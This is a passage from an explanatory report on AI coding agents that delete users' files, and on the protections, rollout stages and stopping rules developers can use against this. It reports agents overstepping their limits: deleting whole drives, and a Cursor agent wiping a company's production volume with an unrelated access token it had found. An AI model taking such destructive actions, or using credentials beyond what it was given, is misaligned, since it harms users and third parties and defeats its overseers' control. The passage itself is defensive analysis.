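The harness should also prevent anyone from entering bypass mode unknowingly. Claude Code won't let a project's own settings file turn on bypass mode. Otherwise, someone could download a stranger's project and lose every permission prompt without choosing to.

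### Protections that survive bypass mode

Better defaults do little for people who stay in bypass mode, and those users may suffer most of the permanent losses. In the invented release used earlier to estimate harm, the agent caused 1.40 permanent losses per million sessions, 1.25 of them in bypass mode. If the checks in other modes stopped 99% of destructive actions instead of 90%, the total would fall by 10%, to about 1.27. Halving the share of bypass users who couldn't recover their files would cut the total by 45%, to about 0.78.

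A harness can refuse a few deletions that almost nobody wants. In bypass mode, Claude Code asks before deleting a home directory and shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If nobody answers, Anthropic says, Claude Code refuses the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately. An agent working overnight can therefore continue the rest of its task without deleting the user's home directory.

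Another auto mode rule addresses the kind of ambiguity behind the July deletions. If a forced deletion uses a variable as its target and the check can't tell which folder the variable refers to, auto mode blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path. A path like `/Users/anna` is much easier to recognise as a home directory than a variable that was supposed to hold a temporary folder.

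People can turn off the home-directory check in bypass mode. Anthropic tells them to do so only in an isolated environment whose contents they can lose without serious harm. Turning it off is reasonable for someone whose home directory is an empty folder in a container. But if false alarms lead people to use the option on ordinary computers, it will create the same problem as a strict default.

The harness could also move deleted files to a recoverable folder and keep them for, say, a week. Files deleted through the Windows file manager normally go to the Recycle Bin, but files deleted from the command line do not. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking Google's Antigravity agent to delete the working folders from a session in July 2026. The agent's command instead deleted files across the C: drive, and none of them went to the Recycle Bin.

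Moving a folder within the same disk is usually almost instant, because the operating system changes the recorded location and leaves the contents where they are. The main drawback is that the moved files still take up space. Someone who asked the agent to free 50 GB won't get that space until the files are permanently deleted, so the harness would need to let the user do that. The protection also has to work at the level of the file system, because a replacement for `rm` would miss deletions made through Python.

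A recoverable folder doesn't help recover overwritten files, which were slightly more common than deleted ones in the cases Zhong and colleagues studied. Snapshots cover both, because they preserve the earlier contents. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, have built-in snapshots, but people whose files are on another file system would have to move them first. Zhong and colleagues point out that restoring a whole file system can discard changes the user made after the snapshot. The agent also must not be able to delete the snapshots, or one mistake could destroy both the files and their backups.

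The harness could check for a backup before unlocking bypass mode. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code already does not start in bypass mode with administrator privileges unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox. A backup check could let the session proceed if it was in a disposable container or if the computer had completed a backup in the past week. Otherwise, the harness could offer to create a snapshot.

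An outright refusal would probably lead some people to switch to another product, so the snapshot has to be quick. Even if the check was sometimes wrong, users would learn more about their own risk from a message such as "No backup since March" than from a general warning that agents can make mistakes.

### A file system built for agents

Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system called YoloFS that combines several of these protections. The agent works on top of the real disk, but its changes don't reach the original files straight away. If the agent deletes a photograph, it can no longer see the photograph, but the original stays where it was. The user reviews the changes at the end of the session, and only the user can decide whether to keep them.

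By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can then notice an unexpected deletion, restore the earlier state and try something else. Reading a secret can't be undone this way, so YoloFS asks the user before letting the agent open files in sensitive places. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues created 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. One code formatter, for instance, also deleted documentation. Ordinary Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

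In the remaining three cases, Claude saw the changes but considered them normal. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude assumed this was how the deployment was supposed to work. The real files were intact in all three because the user had not yet approved the changes.

This final review still depends on the user's attention. People reject plans much more often than individual commands, which suggests they may read one summary more carefully than fifty prompts. But a session that changes thousands of files would produce a very long list, and nobody appears to have tested how well tired users review one.

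YoloFS interrupted users less than ordinary Claude Code did. On 112 simple file tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and Claude Code completed almost all the tasks with or without YoloFS. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end, when YoloFS copied more than 100,000 changed files to the real disk.

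The projects in the 11 destructive tasks had no more than 41 lines of code each, and an agent might find unexpected changes harder to spot in a larger project. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have protected Shumer's Mac, and it can't undo changes to a remote database such as Grigorev's. Still, it shows that a developer can remove most prompts without making every mistake permanent.

### Whether users have accepted the risk

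Many people think that someone who turns off an agent's protections should bear the loss. Someone replied to the Antigravity user, "It is your fault", on the grounds that a program does what its user tells it to do. Some victims agree. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion of his database (Fortune, 2026).

This argument has some merit. People should be free to take risks with their own files, and some have good reasons for using bypass mode. Protections also use disk space and sometimes interfere with work. A developer that ignored these drawbacks would drive away the people it was trying to protect.

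But accepting a risk means little if people don't understand it. Another user in the Windows thread believed that Full Access applied only to one project folder. A student in the same thread had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and lost about 700 GB, possibly including college work. The student didn't say which permission mode was on, but asked OpenAI to add safeguards against deletions in specific directories. Someone who has never seen an agent delete the wrong folder may think a warning about "risk" refers only to a broken project.

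The Antigravity user made a different point about consent, saying that the agent had repeatedly asked for permission while working correctly and that this had trained them to click "approve". It is unclear whether this explains the loss. The user first wrote that Antigravity, in its default configuration, had run the command without asking, but another contributor replied that it asks before running commands unless the user has automated approval. The user also first called the loss irreversible but later recovered most of the files from cloud storage. Even so, the complaint about repeated prompts matches the experience of the paid testers, who became worse at spotting danger as they saw more prompts.

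Developers also share some responsibility for the choice. OpenAI's researchers say its restrictions frustrate people into using Full Access. After the July deletions, OpenAI's Sottiaux said, in the statement Slashdot quoted, that the model should not behave this way even with every protection off. Users can accept that a mode is risky without accepting every defect in the model that runs in it.

The argument from consent is weakest when other people suffer the loss. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes an incident at PocketOS, a company whose customers relied on it for booking records. A Cursor agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token only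 for managing web domains. PocketOS's customers, who had not accepted any warning from Cursor, had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand.

Someone who turns on bypass mode has asked the agent to stop interrupting. A developer can still keep snapshots on and have deleted files moved to a recoverable folder, because neither interrupts the user. Refusing to delete the home directory does override the user's choice, though very rarely. A user with a disposable machine should be able to turn that refusal off, but this should take a separate decision, because someone who wants fewer prompts hasn't necessarily agreed to risk losing all their files.

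### Defaults for three kinds of user

A developer can't always tell what kind of user it has, so it should start with settings suited to a person who has a lot to lose and little protection. Someone with a disposable virtual machine can change those settings in a minute, but a hobbyist who starts with settings meant for that machine could lose years of photographs.

Isolated environments are also becoming easier to use. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) introduces prototype tools that run every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi inside a separate Linux sandbox. The commands can reach only the folders and network addresses that the user allows, and the simplest demonstration takes two commands to start. An agent can still damage any real folder that the user connects, so it is safer to give it a copy.

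The recommendations below follow from the evidence on each mode. They apply when the professional keeps a copy of the project on another machine and the virtual machine holds no personal files or valuable credentials.

| | Hobbyist on a laptop | Professional with version control | Disposable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting mode** | Automatic check inside a sandbox | Automatic check inside a sandbox; careful manual review for production systems | Bypass mode |
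| **Before a long session** | Back up personal files or take a snapshot | Commit recent work and send it to the other machine | Copy in only the files the task needs |
| **If the user wants bypass mode** | Require a recent backup or offer a snapshot; suggest an isolated environment | Keep production credentials out of reach and take a snapshot | Allow it, with network access limited to what the task needs |
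| **Protections to keep on** | Refusal to delete the home directory, recoverable deletion, snapshots | The same, including for files that Git doesn't track | None needed for the machine's own files |
| **Main remaining danger** | Leaked passwords; a backup that doesn't restore | Uncommitted work; damage to shared systems | Leaks of the copied files; damage through any connected folder or account |

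## Staging a rollout when volunteers go first

Realistic tests and good defaults still leave some faults undiscovered, because users' machines vary more than any set of test machines a developer can build. Most developers therefore use a staged rollout, releasing a new version to one group of users at a time and deciding after each group whether to continue. The order of the groups affects who meets an unknown fault first and how likely the developer is to notice it.

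### The usual stages and whom they select

| Stage | Who takes part | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Personal computers, beginners, discouraged settings |
| Invited partners | Customers the developer chooses | Machines that no IT department looks after |
| Opt-in preview | People who ask for it | Cautious people and those who never open the settings |
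| Random percentage | Anyone, whether they want it or not | Rare configurations, if the percentage is small |
| General release | Everyone else | Little, but a fault can now reach everyone |

Staff are easy to reach and can describe a fault precisely, but they tend to use the settings their company recommends. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by text processed. An internal stage could therefore involve heavy use of a new model but few sessions in Full Access.

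People close to a product can also be too kind about it. Independent game developers interviewed for *Pre-Release Experimentation in Indie Game Development* (2024) found that friends and family tended to approve of their work. A friendly tester would still report a deleted home directory, but might not bother to report a near miss.

Invited partners come from outside the company, but they are rarely typical users. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, describes how Microsoft releases a product to a series of audiences called "rings". Some customers also try products early under non-disclosure agreements. Such a customer probably has managed laptops and backups, and if an agent deleted something, the non-disclosure agreement might prevent the customer from warning others. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 also relied on approved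 partners, and the file deletions became public only after the general release.

In a random percentage rollout, chance decides who goes first. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes offering a new version of an Android app to a small share of phones, then raising the share to 100%. Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the canary with a control group that stays on the old version, because a before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of unrelated events.

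### How volunteers differ from other users

The best measurement of volunteer bias in software comes from antivirus users. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) compared about 77,000 devices running a test version of ESET's security software with about 499,000 running the standard one. Anyone could download the test version, which offered free use and early access as incentives.

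The volunteers were somewhat younger than ordinary users, and more likely to be IT technicians and to have the newest version of Windows. Their hardware was similar. The two groups differed most in where they lived, with only three countries appearing in both groups' top ten. Stavova and colleagues concluded that the volunteers represented ordinary users reasonably well.

That conclusion may not carry over to agents, whose danger depends heavily on a few settings and on backups, which the study did not measure. Two of the study's other findings are still relevant. Volunteers rated the data on their computers about as private as other users did (4.68 and 4.69 on a six-point scale), so they don't seem to have been testing on spare machines, though only about 7% of volunteers and 5% of other users answered that questionnaire. Volunteers were more than twice as likely to open the screen for changing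 the installation folder, although only 2.6% of them did so.

A random sample can be skewed too if the stage is short. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. Under the paper's assumptions, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias.

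For an agent, this bias distorts counts of people more than counts of sessions. One day's sessions can be a fair sample of all sessions, so the loss rate per session may be about right. But the sample will include few occasional users, so the developer will learn little about what happens to someone who opens the agent once a month and has forgotten which mode it is in.

### The chance of catching a fault

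Suppose a new release has a fault that destroys files once in every 100,000 risky sessions, meaning sessions in the risky configuration. In a stage of *n* sessions, of which a share *s* are risky, the chance that the fault appears at least once is

P = 1 − e^(−n × s × r)

where *r* is the rate of loss per risky session. The table applies this to a stage of 100,000 sessions. The last column assumes that only one victim in ten tells the developer.

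| Who is in the stage | Risky share | Chance that the fault appears | Chance that the developer hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved partners on managed machines | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A mixed group | 25% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Eager volunteers | 60% | 45% | 5.8% |

The partners use managed machines, which protect them from the fault but also hide it. The volunteers are 45 times as likely as the partners to reveal the fault, but only because one of them loses files. Even the volunteers miss it more often than not, so a volunteer stage with no reported problems is weak evidence that a release is safe.

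The last column matters more than the choice of group. If the developer learned of every loss, it would have a 22% chance of discovering the fault with the mixed group, nearly four times its chance with eager volunteers who mostly don't report their losses.

Finding a fault early also limits the damage while the developer responds. OpenAI publicly explained the July deletions a week after the general release. If a general release ran 10 million sessions a week and a quarter of them were risky, this hypothetical fault would destroy files in about 25 sessions a week. In a volunteer stage of 100,000 sessions a week, it would destroy files in an average of 0.6 sessions a week.

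A developer that records blocked commands may be able to discover destructive ones without anyone losing files. If the model issues a particular destructive command once per 100,000 sessions in every mode, 100,000 sandboxed sessions have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, a higher chance than the eager volunteers' sessions have. Sandboxed sessions won't reveal every fault, because people may give an agent different tasks in bypass mode, and some faults are in parts of the harness that only bypass mode uses.

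### A file-deleting update that reached volunteers first

In October 2018, Microsoft released a Windows 10 update that deleted some people's files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get it at that point. Microsoft paused the release after two days. Reports of lost files amounted to 0.01% of installations.

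The update deleted files because Microsoft wrongly assumed that the folders it was removing were empty. Windows lets people move folders such as Documents to another drive, and after the previous update some who had done so complained about an empty duplicate folder in the old location. Microsoft added code to remove the duplicates, but on some machines the old folder still contained files.

A smaller group of volunteers, the Windows Insiders who test unfinished versions, had reported missing files up to three months earlier, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem*. Most of the reports had between three and ten votes from other testers, so they ranked below more popular complaints.

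Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* adds, citing unnamed sources, that engineers saw the volunteers' reports of the bug but mistook them for an older problem. In that problem, Windows signed people into a temporary account with an empty Documents folder after some updates, while their files remained untouched in their usual account. Users with either problem reported that their files were gone.

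Microsoft was stricter about volunteers when it resumed the release on 13 November. According to Microsoft's *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018), the company limited how quickly the update reached people who asked for it and withheld it from devices with a known problem, even if their owners requested it.

### Filling each configuration in turn

A stage usually ends after a set time or once it reaches a set percentage of users. For an agent, the developer should also require a minimum number of sessions in each configuration, because a large total can include very few sessions in some of them. At LinkedIn, which has millions of daily visitors, 60% of experiments affected fewer than 10% of active users (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018, *SQR*).

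The quotas could be 100,000 sessions in a sandbox, 100,000 in bypass mode inside containers, and 100,000 in bypass mode on personal computers. The developer doesn't need a quota of people without backups, because it can work out afterwards what users would have lost without a backup. It can therefore limit the last group to people with a fresh snapshot, and offer to take one for anyone else who wants to join.

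The developer should fill these quotas in that order, so bypass mode on personal computers comes last. In the meantime, people who use bypass mode would keep the previous model or try the new one in a sandbox. Some will resent waiting, and a few may move to a competitor. But a two-week delay is easier to accept than a permanent restriction, and by then the developer will have seen most of the common destructive commands fail harmlessly.

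### Deciding in advance when to stop

A developer that has announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result, so it should write the rules for stopping before the first session. At LinkedIn, the people responsible for each measure of the site's health decide beforehand how much harm a new feature may do to it in a day. The risk of extending a feature to a share *q* of traffic is

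R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in the measure among affected users, *r* is the share of traffic affected, and *g* and *h* stop either share from falling below a minimum. Without these minimums, the product would be close to zero even if a tiny group were severely harmed. The formula therefore gives some protection to a badly affected minority, such as people in bypass mode.

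Xu and colleagues also use a sequential test, which accounts for daily checks of the results. With an ordinary test, repeated checks give a dangerous feature more chances to look safe. Xu and colleagues tried their method on data from 484 past experiments. It would have halted 29% of them before they reached half of users, and the rest would have reached that point in about half the usual time.

LinkedIn recommends continuing a rollout if the test is still inconclusive after seven days. This part of its method is sensible for a web page, where a large effect would have shown up by then and the company can reverse a mistake. It would be dangerous for an agent, because a fault that destroys files once in 100,000 sessions would normally leave the test inconclusive after seven days.

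A simple rule for agents could count confirmed losses. Suppose the old version destroys files once in 100,000 risky sessions, and the new one is in a stage with 60,000 of them. If the developer withdrew the release after a single loss, it would withdraw 45% of releases that were no worse than the old one. If it waited for a second loss, the figures would be:

| New version compared with the old | Chance of withdrawing it |
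|---|---|
| Equally safe | 12% |
| Twice as dangerous | 34% |
| Ten times as dangerous | 98% |

A small stage can reveal a disastrous rate of losses but will usually miss a doubling of the rate. The expansion should still pause after the first loss while engineers read the log, because one transcript may reveal a cause they can reproduce in a test. If they can reproduce it, they should fix it without waiting for a second loss.

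The rule for continuing the rollout also needs to be set in advance. A developer might require 300,000 risky sessions without a loss, so that a release that causes an average of one loss per 100,000 such sessions has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer sees one loss and then decides to extend the stage to 474,000 sessions, the release gets a second chance, which raises its overall probability of passing to 7.6%.

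Too many alarms can also cause trouble. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, because engineers learn to ignore a check that often fails for no reason. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes choosing different checks for different phases and recording how often each check's alarms are right and how many faults it misses.

### Switching a mode off and following up losses

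Google recommends that an app on a user's device check in with a server regularly and download a file that can turn features on or off. The developer can then withdraw a faulty feature without waiting for everyone to install an update. Withdrawing a feature restores a web service, but it doesn't bring back files an agent has already deleted, so the withdrawal has to take effect within hours.

Claude Code has a switch of this kind for auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the company can turn auto mode off from its servers, after which new sessions start in Manual mode. If the server should review an action but returns no result, Claude Code blocks the action. Some sessions don't download Anthropic's feature settings, for instance because the user has turned off telemetry, so a switch that depends on those settings would not affect them.

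Customers can have such a switch too. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets a company's administrators disable bypass mode in Copilot for all their developers. For an agent's developer, it would usually be better to return bypass sessions to the previous model and keep the mode available. Turning it off for everyone would interrupt people working safely in containers and bring back approval prompts for frustrated users.

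The developer also has to investigate every report of missing files, even if few people support it. Microsoft responded to its mistake by letting testers rate a problem's severity, so that a rare but serious report could stand out. Windows Central expected many testers to exaggerate the severity. An agent's developer can check reports more easily because the session log usually shows what the agent ran. With the user's permission, an engineer can check the log for a deletion and ask whether the files have turned up elsewhere before deciding that the report matches a known, harmless fault.

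### How Anthropic changed Claude Code's default

Anthropic's introduction of auto mode is a recent example of a staged change to permissions.

| Time | Who | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public change | Anthropic's staff | Tested internally; now the default for all internal use |
| March 2026 | Team customers, then Enterprise and API customers | Opt-in preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Individual and Team plans | Default for new Claude Code sessions |
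| Late October 2026 | Individual and Team plans | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps |
| By late November 2026 | Every plan and cloud provider | Default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor |

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, administrators could disable the preview, which was off by default in the desktop app. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the August change took effect on the day Anthropic had promised. Anthropic gave companies longer so that administrators could review the change, and said it would email them before the default changed in the apps. Organisations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

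This order protects the systems where a mistake could hurt the most other people, such as a company's customer records. But it puts individuals and small teams first, who are less likely to have an administrator who reads the announcement or checks the backups.

Whether going first was a burden for volunteers depends on how they handled prompts before. Those who approved prompts without reading them probably gained protection sooner than enterprises did, while those who reviewed them carefully may have lost some protection. Little changed for those who had already chosen bypass mode.

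The order also let Anthropic start where it could monitor use most closely, because its telemetry is off by default on cloud services. But Anthropic announced the August change for whole plans at once, rather than for a random half of users first. A later comparison between individuals and enterprises would therefore mix the effect of the default with the effects of their other differences.

One group of users may have received auto mode without anyone planning it. Before version 2.1.302, Claude Code sessions run from a script could start in auto mode if they didn't download Anthropic's feature settings, for example on a cloud provider or with telemetry off. Nobody is present to notice a mistake in such a run, and Anthropic gets little data from it. Newer versions start these runs in Manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless the user allowed it in advance.

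### Whether willing users should go first

Someone has to be the first to run a new agent on a real computer. If volunteers don't, the developer has to pick people at random or release to everyone, and both expose users who never asked to go first. Volunteers want the product, get it early, and can stop using it. They often know enough to write a useful report, and what the developer learns from them protects millions of later users. These are good reasons to prefer volunteers to a random percentage of users for the riskiest stages.

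Nobody can tell volunteers how large the risk is, because the purpose of this stage is to measure it. If 10,000 risky sessions have passed without a loss, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of loss is below about one in 3,300. At that rate, a volunteer who runs 140 risky sessions in a month would have a 4% chance of losing files. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 0.14%. People can consent to an uncertain risk, as volunteers in early drug trials do, but they have to know that it is uncertain and how bad it might be.

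Some people who appear to volunteer don't know they are joining a trial. A person who clicked "check for updates" in October 2018 may have wanted only a security fix, not realizing that the click would make them one of the first to test an update. Someone who installs a new model on its first day because it is at the top of the agent's menu may be equally unaware. A developer that relies on consent should ask for it on a separate screen. It should also turn away people whose machines run shared systems or hold customers' data, because the other people affected haven't consented.

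Developers also owe volunteers at least a plain warning in return for what they learn from them. Anthropic describes skipping all permission prompts as "unsafe in most situations", and the command that does it has "dangerously" in its name. A warning for a trial should be more specific. For example, the developer could tell volunteers that this version may delete files outside their project, how many sessions it has seen in their mode, and that it doesn't yet know how often such deletions happen.

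The developer should publish that rate throughout the stage, with the number of sessions and confirmed losses for each permission mode. OpenAI's counts of severe actions in staff sessions are a start, but they are too broad to help a volunteer decide whether to leave an agent running overnight in Full Access. The developer should commit to publishing before the stage begins, partly because the losses from a bad week would be embarrassing to disclose.

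Help with recovery matters most to the person who has lost something. In 2018, Microsoft offered free help by phone and in its stores, without promising success, and asked people to use the affected device as little as possible. Deleted data often stays on a disk until something writes over it. An agent that keeps working, or tries to repair its own mistake, can therefore make the loss permanent, so the harness should stop the session as soon as a user reports missing files.

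A developer could go further and pay for professional data recovery. With 60,000 risky sessions and a fault rate of one in 100,000, it would expect 0.6 data losses in the whole stage, and snapshots would reduce the number that needed professional recovery. Even if the release were ten times as dangerous, it would expect only about six losses before using snapshots.
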